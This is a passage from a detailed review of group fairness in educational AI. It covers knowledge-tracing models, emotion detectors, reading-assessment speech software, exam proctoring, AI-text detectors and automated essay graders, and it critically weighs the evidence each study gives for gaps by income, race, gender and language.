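| OULAD: male or female | 0.015–0.019 | Less accurate for women; three of four models pass the correction for multiple tests |
| OULAD: poorer or middling home area | 0.004–0.005 | No detectable difference |

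When Eedi students are compared by free school meal status, the ABROCA equals the difference in AUC to three decimal places in every model. The two can match this closely only if the groups' ROC curves cross barely or not at all. The models therefore separated right from wrong answers less well for poorer students at nearly every cut-off.

Other evidence also points to almost no gender gap on Eedi. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) describes a system that withholds a model's least certain predictions. With each of three model architectures, it withheld 19% to 22% of predictions for each gender group, including students of unspecified gender.

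Nobody has shown why poorer students' answers are harder to predict. One possible reason is that students who know less have to guess more on multiple-choice questions, and no model can predict a lucky guess. Another is that there was less data on poorer students. The test set held an average of 148 answers from each student eligible for free meals and 180 from each of the others. Hounzinhin and colleagues found that the AUC of a DKT network on Eedi rose from 0.711 when it used the previous 25 answers to 0.740 with 50 and 0.746 with 100. Since most of that gain came by 50 answers, the difference between 148 and 180 probably explains only a small part of the gap.

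The income comparison also leaves out most of the students, because Eedi has no record of free-meal status for 71% of them. Hounzinhin and colleagues found that students with a record had answered more questions, and less accurately, than those without. An audit can't determine whether the models do better or worse for poor students who have no record.

### The most accurate model had the largest gap

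AKT was the best predictor on Eedi, with an AUC of 0.807 against 0.757 to 0.765 for the others, but it also had the largest gap by income, with an ABROCA of 0.023 against 0.018. When Dang and colleagues compared AKT and DKT on the same resampled students, the two models' ABROCA values differed by 0.005 (95% interval 0.0025 to 0.0068). Random variation in training does not explain this difference, because training each model three times from different random starting points changed its ABROCA by less than 0.001.

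They then removed one component to find the source. AKT gives every question its own difficulty value, an idea from the Rasch model of test theory, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The other three models represent each question only by the skill it belongs to. With only the difficulty values removed, AKT's AUC fell to 0.766 and its ABROCA to 0.018, about the same as the other models' scores.

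This is good evidence that the difficulty component caused both the extra accuracy and the extra gap. It is less clear how the component widens the gap, but Dang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the difficulty values may reflect which students tend to get which questions. For instance, if teachers in poorer schools assign different questions, a question's difficulty value would partly reflect who usually answers it. With the component, AKT also predicted children under 13 better than students aged 16 and over, by 1.7 points of AUC, but it predicted them slightly worse without it.

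AKT's overall AUC was about four points higher than that of DKT, the simpler model, and the gap between richer and poorer students grew by half a point. Unless the students with a recorded income status are very different from the rest, predictions for poorer students also improved, by perhaps three or four points. These results do not really support the conclusion by Dang and colleagues that the better model does some harm to disadvantaged students. They list a return to a simpler model as one option when an audit finds bias, but here that would narrow the gap by making predictions worse for everyone.

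### Single skills and pass marks

As in MATHia, the size of the gap varied by skill. Dang and colleagues computed AKT's ABROCA by income for each of the 195 Eedi skills with at least 100 test answers from both groups. Because small samples inflate ABROCA, they compared the results with those for shuffled group labels. The median was 0.029 in the real data and 0.018 in the shuffled data. After correction for multiple tests, 39 skills showed a significant gap, and the largest was 0.122, five times the overall figure. The true number of skills is probably below 39, because the test shuffled labels across individual answers rather than across students.

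In the Open University data, the conclusion depended on the mark needed for an answer to count as correct. Dang and colleagues repeated the audit with pass marks of 40 (the university's own) and 60.

| Pass mark | Gender: ABROCA | Gender: significant? | Poorer area: significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.032–0.039 | Yes, all four models | Yes, all four models |
| 60 | 0.007–0.014 | No | Not reported |
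| 70 | 0.015–0.019 | Yes, all four models | No |

These significance results are before correction for multiple tests. An auditor could have reported bias by gender and neighborhood, bias by gender alone or no gender bias, depending on the pass mark. The larger values at 40 are not evidence of a larger bias, because 96% of the test assignments passed at that mark. That left only about 1,100 failures across both sexes, and such an imbalance inflates ABROCA. It is harder to explain why the gender gap disappears at 60 and returns at 70, and this inconsistency makes the Open University result much less convincing than the one for free meals on Eedi.

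### Attempts to reduce the gaps

Stinar et al. and Dang et al. both tried reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence so that group membership and correct answers are no longer related in the weighted data. It did not help in MATHia, where the gap on "apply exponent" went from 26.2 to 26.3 points. This is not surprising, because BKT treats identical answers from weak and strong readers alike, whatever the weights. Stinar et al. also restricted the model to three possible slip rates and four guess rates, so a modest change in the weights might not have changed those parameters.

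Reweighting also made no difference for the neural networks, which are far more flexible. On Eedi, the ABROCA by income stayed at 0.018 for three of the models and 0.023 for AKT.

Dang and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict the student's group from the first network's internal signals, while the first is trained to make that prediction fail. With the training at full strength, the second network did no better than chance, as intended, but the gap stayed within 0.0015 of its original value in all cases except one. The exception was AKT on the Open University data, where the gender ABROCA fell from 0.019 to 0.004 but the AUC also fell, from 0.839 to 0.711. Weaker settings preserved accuracy but did not change the gap.

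Dang and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from noisier answers or less data for some students. If so, hiding each student's group from the model probably would not help.

### Country and device on Duolingo

There is little evidence on income outside mathematics. In *Fair Knowledge Tracing in Second Language Acquisition*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used data from the language-learning app Duolingo to compare learners in developed and developing countries. They tested a neural network and a method based on decision trees on three courses: English for Spanish speakers, and Spanish and French for English speakers.

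The ABROCA between the two sets of countries ranged from 0.003 to 0.015. It was largest for English speakers learning Spanish, for whom the decision-tree model had an AUC of 0.835 in developed countries and 0.820 in developing ones. In the French course, the same model did very slightly better in developing countries. The type of device made a bigger difference. The ABROCA was as high as 0.041 between Android and web users, but no more than 0.009 between the two kinds of phone. Both models were less accurate for web users in nearly every comparison.

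Tang and colleagues conclude that the decision trees are more biased against developing countries than the neural network is. But they report no significance tests, and the differences between the two methods are 0.004 or less. The neural network's French results also look wrong, because its AUC is 0.855 for all learners but between 0.71 and 0.73 in every country and device group.

Even with better statistics, country would be only a rough guide to income, because someone in a developing country who studies Spanish through English may well be richer and better educated than most people there. Device is no better a guide, because a web user could be a professional at a desk or a student in a school computer room. The device gap may exist simply because people practice differently with a keyboard than on a phone.

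### How much does a gap of 0.02 matter?

AUC measures how often a model gives a higher probability of success to a question that a student answered correctly than to one that a student in the same group got wrong. On Eedi, DKT ranks about 23 of 100 such pairs the wrong way round, and an AUC gap of 0.02 means that this happens in about two more pairs per hundred for poorer students than for others. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the income comparison rests on more than a million answers from 6,787 students. Dang and colleagues call the gap small in absolute terms and do not claim that it harms students, since nobody has traced its effect on an actual decision about mastery.

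For that decision, it matters more whether the probabilities are too high or too low. Hounzinhin and colleagues provide some evidence from a DKT network trained on Eedi without income data. Poorer students answered correctly 8.2 percentage points less often than others, but the network's average predictions for the two groups differed by only 4.8 points. If the predictions are right on average across all these students, they are about 2.5 points too high for the poorer students and about 1 point too low for the rest. Weaker readers in MATHia showed the same pattern.

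This seems to contradict Dang and colleagues, whose networks predicted success about 11 points less often for poorer students, when the true difference was 7 points. But Dang and colleagues counted how often the probability was above 0.5, while Hounzinhin and colleagues averaged the probabilities. A small shift in probability can move many predictions across a cut-off, so a model can understate the gap on average and still exaggerate it in yes-or-no decisions. Whether a tutor is too generous or too strict with poorer students therefore depends on how it uses the probability.

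Suppose a tutor ends practice when the predicted chance of a right answer reaches 80%, but the prediction is 2.5 points too high. The student's real chance is then 77.5%. By a rough calculation with the additive factor model and the learning rates that Doroudi and Brunskill used, a slow learner would need three more exercises to reach 80%, and a fast learner one or two. That loss is modest for one skill, but it could recur on every skill in a course. It would probably be worst for new students, because the tutor has fewer answers to predict from. In one of the tests by Hounzinhin and colleagues, where the true gap was 10 points, the network predicted a gap of 6.3 points from 25 earlier answers and 8.7 points from 50.

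The choice of model and cut-off can have a much larger effect than this. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) applied the same cut-offs to six models on four public datasets. On data from the tutoring platform ASSISTments, a cut-off of 0.80 let students move on in 89% of student-skill pairs with BKT but only 11% with DKT. The main reason is that BKT estimates the chance that the student knows the skill, while DKT estimates the chance that the next answer will be right, and even a student who knows the skill sometimes makes mistakes.

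Meng and colleagues grouped students by earlier performance, not by race, gender or income. In the most unequal case, the strongest quarter moved on 3.26 times as often as the weakest. Some of that gap is appropriate, because weaker students need more practice. Stricter cut-offs did not reliably narrow the difference in how well the two groups performed after moving on, and they could keep many of the weaker students from moving on at all. If a company replaced BKT with a neural network and kept its old cut-off, it would change practice for far more students than an AUC gap of 0.02 is likely to affect.

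## Do emotion detectors, speech recognizers and cheating monitors work equally well for all students?

Software that judges whether a student is confused, reads well or is cheating has to infer this from how the student clicks, speaks, looks or writes, and these differ between groups for reasons unrelated to learning or honesty. Knowledge tracing, by contrast, starts from answers that a program can usually mark right or wrong. Some of the gaps measured in this software are much larger than those in knowledge tracing, but few of the measurements come from real lessons or exams.

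### Emotion detectors

An emotion detector, which researchers call an affect detector, can estimate a student's emotions from tutoring software logs, without a camera. To build one, developers have observers in a classroom watch one student at a time and note whether that student seems bored, confused, frustrated or absorbed in the work. During the same lesson, the software logs every answer, hint request and pause. Developers then train a model to match patterns in the logs to the observers' labels, so that it can estimate emotions in classrooms without observers.

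A tutoring system can use an emotion detector's estimate to offer a frustrated student a hint or a bored one a harder exercise, and a dashboard can show the teacher who seems confused. If the detector misses confusion more often in one group, those students get less help. Baker and Hawn warn that a school could misuse a disengagement detector meant to guide support by basing participation grades on it.

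In 2014, Jaclyn Ocumpaugh and colleagues built detectors of four emotional states for middle-school students who used ASSISTments in the northeastern United States. Detectors trained on students from one type of community (urban, suburban or rural) did not work well for students from the other two. Training on data from all three groups helped only in part. According to Baker and Hawn, the pooled detectors worked less well for each group than detectors trained on that group alone. The study is more than a decade old and compared types of community rather than races or incomes, so it is better evidence for testing a detector before using it with a new group of students than for how well current detectors perform.

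Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, tested four newer detectors in MATHia, using students in a small northeastern city with many immigrants. Instead of relying on school records, they asked students to answer the question "Who am I?" twenty times and grouped them by what they wrote. A student counted as a girl, or as West African, only if she mentioned it. ("West African" stands in for one nationality, which the researchers withheld to protect the students' privacy.)

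The observers recorded concentration 591 times, confusion 109 times, boredom 86 times and frustration 42 times. The detectors used 157 features of the log, mainly from the 20 seconds before each observation. The researchers tested them on students not included in the training data. The table shows the AUC.

| Detector | All students | Boys | Girls | West African | Other stated backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
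| Boredom | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Confusion | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Concentration | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Frustration | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The confusion detector was barely better than guessing for West African students and did worse for girls than for boys. But it did not do worst for any one group throughout, and the groups are tiny, with 13 boys, 21 girls and 18 West African students. If the labels were spread evenly over the students, the boys account for about nine observations of confusion and the girls for about fourteen. By a standard approximation, the 0.10 gap between boys and girls would then have a standard error of about 0.13, so chance could easily explain it. The paper also gives conflicting counts, with 95 students in the analysis but 183 in the table of groups.

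Nasiar and colleagues found that detector performance differed most between students who described themselves differently as learners, and they suggest that such identities may matter more than race or gender. The frustration detector had an AUC of 0.94 for students who wrote things like "not great at math" and 0.70 for those who wrote nothing about themselves as learners. The first group had ten students, who together probably supplied two or three observations of frustration. The study made 56 comparisons of AUC without significance tests, and some large gaps were bound to appear by chance. The researchers treat the gaps as reasons for larger studies, not as proof of bias.

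The evidence is clearer that the detectors are weak for everyone. With an AUC of 0.65, the confusion detector ranks a confused moment below an unconfused one about a third of the time. The study tested the detectors on recorded data, so it shows their errors but not how those errors would affect a lesson. Cameras may add another problem. In a 2024 study cited by Nasiar and colleagues, Ashwin and Biswas found that detectors based on facial images made more mistakes with darker-skinned students.

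### Reading tutors that listen

Schools already use speech software to assess large numbers of young children. New Mexico has required Amira, a program that listens to children read aloud, from kindergarten to second grade since the 2025–26 school year (Robbins, 2026, *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments*). Amira tutors, tests reading and screens for dyslexia, so a scoring error could lead to unnecessary extra lessons or hide a real difficulty.

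Unlike a dictation program, a reading tutor already has the text, so it only has to decide whether the child read each word correctly. It compares the recording with the expected pronunciation, marks each word right or wrong, and counts the correct words per minute, a common measure of reading fluency. But a different pronunciation can sound like a misreading. For example, many speakers of African American English drop the final "r" of "feather", so a child who does this may have read the word correctly.

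Five leading speech recognition programs made twice as many errors with African American speakers as with white ones, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret black speakers* (2020). The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, which points to pronunciation rather than grammar or vocabulary. The likely cause is training data that consists mostly of white Americans' speech. But these were general-purpose programs, not ones built to score children's reading.

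The most detailed figures on a deployed reading tutor come from its maker, Amira Learning. In *Delivering Equity* (2026), the company says it trained the software on more than 100,000 hours of children's speech, half of it from schools where students of color make up over 75% of enrollment. The people who labeled reading errors were told not to count accent or dialect as an error. On recordings held back for testing, the software agreed with expert labels on 95.6% of words read by African American children, 95.1% of those read by English learners and 95.1% overall.

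A spring 2026 comparison with human scorers at seven schools in a Texas district gave less even results. The software agreed with the human scorers on 97.2% of words read by children whose first language was English and 95.8% of words read by other children. The disagreement rate was therefore 50% higher for the second group (4.2% versus 2.8%). Amira Learning attributes the difference to ordinary variation between scorers. The comparison covered almost 300,000 words, but words read by the same child are not independent, so chance could explain more of the difference than that number suggests.

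High percentages of agreement also overstate how well the software judges reading, because children read most words correctly. If they misread one word in twenty, a program that accepted every word would agree with a human on 95% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.71 for native speakers in Texas and 0.68 for the others. Neither measure distinguishes between rejecting a correctly read word, which harms a child with an accent, and accepting a misread word, which hides a need for help.

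Amira Learning's larger tables show no consistent gap by race or income. Human scorers and the software agreed slightly less often about Black children than white children in kindergarten, and slightly more often in first and second grade. For low-income children, agreement was equal or higher in every grade. In first grade, agreement was 0.91 for English learners and 0.94 for other children. The company instead emphasizes that English learners' scores were highly consistent across test items, but a program that marked down the same accent on every item would also produce consistent scores.

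New Mexico's results are harder to interpret than Amira Learning suggests. After the state replaced a keyboard-based test with the company's test, Amira, the share of English learners flagged as struggling readers fell from 54% to 40%, while the share of other children flagged fell from 29% to 24%. But the whole test changed, not just the scoring of speech. Spoken tasks carry the most weight in kindergarten and first grade. In kindergarten, the gap between English learners and other children in the share of proficient readers grew from 21.0 to 23.6 percentage points. Amira Learning counts this as a narrowing because the English learners' rate rose from 33% to 41% of the other children's rate.

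Researchers compared similar software from SoapBox Labs with trained human scorers on answers from 429 American kindergartners. The software gives each answer a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the user chooses the cut-off for accepting an answer.

| Task and group | Accepted by humans | Accepted by software, cut-off 50 | Accepted by software, cut-off 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading words: Black children | 92% | 84% | 52% |
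| Reading words: white children | 78% | 72% | 46% |
| Naming pictures: Black children | 53% | 53% | 34% |
| Naming pictures: white children | 69% | 64% | 44% |
| Blending sounds: Black children | 59% | 23% | 9% |
| Blending sounds: white children | 74% | 25% | 11% |

At the strict cut-off, the software lowered Black children's word-reading scores by 40 points and white children's by 32, but in picture naming it lowered white children's scores more. In the blending task, where children join separate sounds into a word, the software gave the two groups almost the same score because it rejected most of the answers that humans accepted. The human scores are not a perfect standard either, since listeners tend to judge speakers who share their dialect more favorably.

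All these comparisons measure scoring and do not show whether children with accents ended up in the wrong reading group. New Mexico schools have meanwhile begun to leave Amira for other reasons. *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools* (Romero, 2026) reports that 18 districts and charter schools had chosen another test by September 1, 2026. The objections that Robbins and Romero report concern voice recordings, transparency and general accuracy, not a measured gap by race or language.

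### Exam monitoring

Automated exam monitoring spread quickly in 2020, when the pandemic moved university exams into students' homes. The software films the student through a webcam and runs a face detector on the video. It may also track gaze, movement or sound. If the face disappears or a second one appears, the software flags the recording, and the instructor is supposed to review it. If the detector cannot find a dark-skinned student's face in a badly lit room, the software may flag the student as if they had left.

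The clearest evidence from real exams comes from *Racial, Skin Tone, and Sex Disparities in Automated Proctoring Software*, a 2022 paper by Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues. It analyzed the proctoring program Respondus Monitor's results for several hundred students at the University of Louisville. The program flagged Black students and students with darker skin for review significantly more often than others. It flagged women with the darkest skin far more often than dark-skinned men or lighter-skinned students of either sex. Analyzing race or sex alone would have understated this disparity.

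More cheating is unlikely to explain the disparity, since it would have to be concentrated among dark-skinned women. However, the evidence comes from one program at one university. A flag is only a request for review, so the study measured unequal suspicion in real use, not unequal punishment. Unequal suspicion is itself a harm if students know about it.

In 2021 *The Verge* reported on a separate test of face detection alone. A researcher identified the face-detection models in software from Proctorio, another monitoring company, and ran them on nearly 11,000 photographs. The models failed to find a face in 57% of the pictures of Black people and 40% of those of white people. The high failure rates for both groups suggest that the photographs were harder than typical webcam images, so the test is better evidence of a racial difference than of how often detection fails in exams.

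One student's complaint shows how hard it is to establish discrimination in a single case. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, had trouble getting Proctorio to detect her face and took exams with a lamp shining on it. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination, so the university had to disprove it. In October 2023 the institute accepted the university's evidence that the software had not disadvantaged her, but it ruled that the university had handled her complaint badly. That decision is consistent with the Louisville result, because a program can flag one group more often on average without causing a particular student's trouble.

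Some vendors and universities limited or dropped automated monitoring before the Louisville study appeared. In 2021, the monitoring company ProctorU stopped selling exam monitoring without human proctors after finding that instructors reviewed only about one in ten flagged sessions. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign decided the same year to drop Proctorio, citing problems for students with disabilities. The University of British Columbia restricted monitoring that relies on automated analysis. Human review can correct a false flag only if somebody watches the recording. Even then, a reviewer who sees mostly dark-skinned students flagged may come to expect them to cheat.

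### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text look for cheating in the prose itself. Many of them rely on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th word, based on the words before it. If the model gave every word a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their text has low perplexity. People who write in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, so their text can have low perplexity too.

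In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly classed 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written but made almost no mistakes with the American ones. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which presents the experiment, reports that the TOEFL essays flagged by every detector had markedly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays, meaning that a language model could predict their wording more easily.

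The two groups of essay writers differed in age and in the questions they answered, as well as in first language. Liang and colleagues partly addressed these other differences in a second step, by asking ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The error rate fell to about 12%. When they had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, false alarms rose sharply. These results support word choice as the cause, but they also mean that the detectors were less likely to flag the TOEFL essays as AI-written after an AI had edited them.

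*Style as a Confound* (2026) proposes comparing detector scores for the same non-native author's academic document before and after professional editing. The author and content stay the same, so a change in score must come from the language. In a comparison between different writers, higher scores for non-native writers could also reflect their subject, the conventions of their discipline or personal habits.

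Later results differ from the 2023 finding, at least for longer texts and other detectors. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, reported that its own detector produced significantly more false alarms for non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. This result deserves some caution because the company was testing its own product. But in 2024, researchers at the Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, also found no bias against non-native writers. Their detectors, built from a large, carefully chosen sample of GRE essays, were almost perfectly accurate.

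The results are compatible if the bias depends on the detector. Liang and colleagues tested general-purpose products from early 2023 on short essays, while the GRE detectors were trained on the same kind of essay they later classified, written by both native and non-native writers. A university cannot assume that its own detector resembles either. These tests measure how often software misclassifies essays of known origin, not how often students are actually accused, because a teacher may dismiss a false alarm or act on it.

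A student wrongly flagged by an AI detector has little way to disprove the result, because the detector gives only a score, with no copied source to check as there can be with a plagiarism checker. Even a low error rate produces many such cases at a large institution. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023 after calculating that a 1% false-positive rate, the figure Turnitin gave, would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers among the 75,000 the university submitted in 2022. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic students' writing for AI text.

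The best-known evidence on race comes from a survey published in 2024 by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, in which 20% of Black teenagers said a teacher had wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated, compared with 7% of white and 10% of Latino teenagers. These accusations come from real schools, but the figures rely on students' own accounts and do not separate the software's errors from teachers' suspicions. Even a detector with the same error rate for every group would lead to more false accusations against Black students if teachers checked their essays with it more often.

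## Do automated graders score some groups lower for the same quality of work?

Researchers have compared automated essay graders' scores by race and country since at least 2009, and no group has fared worst in every comparison. Some programs, for example, scored Asian students higher than human raters did, and others scored them lower.

The older kind of grader measures features of the text. The first version of Project Essay Grade (PEG), from 1966, relied on surface features such as word counts and sentence length, as Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, recount. E-rater, the program of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), added measures of grammar, usage, style and organization. In its simplest form, such a grader predicts the score as a weighted sum:

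Score = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each f is a feature, such as the number of errors per hundred words, and each w is its weight. Developers choose the weights that best reproduce the scores human raters gave to a set of training essays. The sum reflects whether an argument is sound only if sound arguments correlate with some feature the program can count. Today's PEG combines more than 800 features with a neural network, but it is still trained on human scores.

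A large language model (LLM) can grade without any scored essays. A teacher pastes the scoring guide and the essay into a chatbot and asks for a score, and the model's standard of quality comes from its general training. Scored examples bring its scores closer to those of human raters. On 541 essays by third and fourth graders, Huang and Wilson measured agreement with human raters by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.72 when the prompt described an experienced rater and included five scored essays. PEG reached 0.76 and a second human rater 0.91. Developers can also fine-tune an LLM by training it further on scored essays, which makes it depend on the human scores much as PEG does.

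### Comparing the software with human raters

The standard test of fairness takes the gap between machine and human scores in each group and divides it by the spread of the scores:

Standardized difference = (average machine score − average human score) / standard deviation

A grader may be too strict or too generous with everyone, so only a difference between groups in how far its scores depart from human raters' scores points to bias. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, trained a small neural network on 10,875 argumentative essays by American students and tested it on 2,000 more. Its scores were higher than the raters' by 0.146 standard deviations for white students, 0.148 for Black students, 0.163 for Asian American students and 0.169 for Hispanic students. The network was thus slightly more generous to the other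 groups than to white students, by about a fiftieth of a standard deviation at most among these four. These averages hardly support the paper's conclusion that the network is biased toward features of white students' writing because white students wrote 47% of the training essays. The network agreed with the raters a little better on white students' essays (a kappa of 0.84, against 0.81 for the others), but agreement was about the same for Hispanic students, who wrote 28% of the training essays, as for Asian American students, who wrote 4%.

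The test assumes that the human scores are right. Suppose raters take half a point off essays that contain features of African American English. A program trained on those scores learns to take off the same half point, and the standardized difference shows no bias. A program that ignored dialect would seem to favor Black students. This can happen even if raters don't know a student's race, because the writing gives some clue to it. A small network that Badola and colleagues trained to predict race from the essays was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 44% for always guessing "white".

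Comparing only students with the same human score looks like a stricter test, but it is also flawed because human scores contain some chance error. If a group's average is m and the reliability of the raters is r, essays with a human score of h have an expected true quality of m + r(h − m). With a reliability of 0.8 and two groups whose averages are 4 and 3, essays that raters scored 3.5 have an expected true quality of 3.6 in the stronger group and 3.4 in the weaker one. A perfect grader would therefore seem to favor the stronger group by 0.2 points.

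Huang and Wilson found that PEG's scores were less accurate for English learners than for other children, but the group difference was not significant at equal human scores. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the reverse pattern, and Huang and Wilson conclude that the LLMs carry a subtler bias. However, group membership explained an additional 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in the LLMs' errors and 0.6% in PEG's. That difference is small, and chance error in the human scores could account for some of it.

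### E-rater

ETS researchers ran the first large comparisons. In 2009 they found that e-rater gave Hispanic and Asian American eleventh graders significantly higher scores than human raters did, while it was more accurate for white and African American students. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, then compared scores by gender, ethnicity and country. The earlier pattern did not recur among GRE test takers. Baker and Hawn report that a later version of e-rater instead gave African Americans substantially lower scores than human raters did on some types of essay, and that a 2018 study found the same. The gaps were notable by race and country but small by gender.

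On the TOEFL, e-rater gave writers from China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Korea higher scores than human raters did. One possible reason, according to The Hechinger Report, is that some of these students had memorized well-structured paragraphs. Human raters easily noticed that the paragraphs were off-topic, but a program that counts errors and measures structure would score them highly. If so, the human raters' scores were more accurate. No such explanation is available for the eleventh graders, so it is unclear whether e-rater overrated them or the human raters underrated them.

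These gaps had limited consequences because ETS relies on e-rater alone only for practice tests and combines it with human scores in real exams. On the older GRE, ETS used e-rater as a check on the human score, which kept the gaps from affecting examinees' results. There is no such check when a teacher copies a chatbot's grade into a gradebook.

### GPT-4o and Asian American students

In 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays that American students in grades 8 to 12 had written between 2015 and 2019. Expert raters had already scored them from 1 to 6. Neither the raters nor the model was given the students' race. According to The Hechinger Report, which obtained the unpublished analysis, GPT-4o scored every group lower than the raters did, and the gap was largest for Asian Americans.

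| | Human average | GPT-4o average | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Asian American students | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

White, Black and Hispanic students each lost about 0.9 points. Johnson and Zhang estimated that Asian Americans lost about a quarter of a point more, a difference they called unfair, though not very large, and could not explain.

One possible explanation is that GPT-4o compressed the range of scores, which lowers scores more for any group with a high average. It almost never gave top marks, awarding three 6s while the human raters awarded 732. Asian Americans were the strongest writers in the sample, 0.6 points above the overall average by the human scores and 0.4 points above it by GPT-4o's. A model that added two thirds of a point for every point from the raters would produce the whole gap even if it responded only to quality.

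That explanation fits the scores of white and Black students less well. In the essays that Badola and colleagues used, which come from the same collection, raters gave white students about half a point more than Black students. If the same was true in the ETS sample, a squeezed scale should have lowered white students' scores by nearly 0.2 points more than Black students' scores, but both groups lost about the same amount. So the scale probably explains part of the Asian American penalty, and something in how GPT-4o judged the writing may explain the rest.

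The prompt may also have mattered. Johnson and Zhang gave GPT-4o no sample essays. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, gave it one sample essay for each score and the share of essays that had earned that score. On about 5,200 other essays, its average scores were close to the human averages for every racial and income group, and did not differ significantly from them for Asian and Pacific Islander students. The extra penalty had disappeared, either because of the examples or because the essays were different.

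Burleigh and colleagues emphasize that GPT-4o scored Black students 0.71 standard deviations below Asian students. The human raters also scored Black students lower, so this gap alone is not evidence of bias in the model. However, the model never gave the top score of 6 and bunched its scores in the middle. That hurts excellent writers from any group, and it could most hurt those whose teachers expect little of them and would change their minds after seeing a top score.

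### First language and writing style

LLM graders seem to respond strongly to signs of a writer's first language. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on 480 TOEFL essays and tested it on 12,100 others, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. ETS had published the human ratings only as low, medium or high, so Gayed compared the model's scores within each band. On a five-point scale, speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored higher than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean in every band. The gap was 0.21 points among the essays judged low and about 0.3 points among the rest.

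The number of training essays by speakers of each language did not explain the difference in scores. Korean speakers had written 56 of the essays and Spanish speakers 52, but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

Gayed reasonably leaves open whether this is bias. Raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and only 17% of the Japanese speakers'. When groups differ that much, the German speakers' essays within any band are likely to be better on average, and the chance error described above pushes in the same direction. But in a 2025 study that Gayed discusses, Liu, Qi and Lu compared a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 directly with human ratings. The model scored all four language groups they tested too high, and German speakers by the most, 0.29 standard deviations. A band that is too wide cannot explain that result. The result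 is also roughly the opposite of e-rater's record on the same exam, where Chinese and Korean writers gained from the software.

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested whether writing style affects grades when the content stays the same. They wrote 60 answers in standard academic English, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, then rewrote each in three ways meant to preserve the content. Two open models graded every version from 1 to 10. The models were told to ignore grammar, spelling and informal language, but they still gave the rewritten essays lower scores.

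| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, only one of the twelve differences was significant. Qwen scored mathematics answers with non-native phrasing 0.40 points lower. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that bias grows as grading becomes more subjective. That is plausible, but both models gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers, which left little room for a penalty to appear. Some of the loss in essays may also reflect lower quality, because it is hard to turn an argument into slang without weakening it. The models date from 2024, and the answers came from researchers imitating students.

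### Mathematics and family income

*Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a study presented at the American Educational Research Association's 2026 meeting, found that LLMs graded the same mathematics work differently depending on the student's apparent income. Mathematics should be the easiest subject to grade fairly, because the grader only has to check the working. The study used two versions of the same student work. The word problems in one mentioned Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals, while those in the other mentioned Dollar General (a discount chain), a pickup truck and quinceañeras. Four of six answers were correct in both versions, so each deserved 67%. Eight LLMs graded each version 30 times.

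| Model | Lower-income version compared with higher-income version |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −10.17 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −2.13 points |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.00 point (not significant) |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Nano, Claude Haiku 3, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 |

The average difference across all models was 1.41 points, which was statistically significant, but without Gemini 2.0 Flash it would have been 0.16. The equal scores from the five models with no difference are little evidence of fairness, because those models gave full marks to work that was one third wrong.

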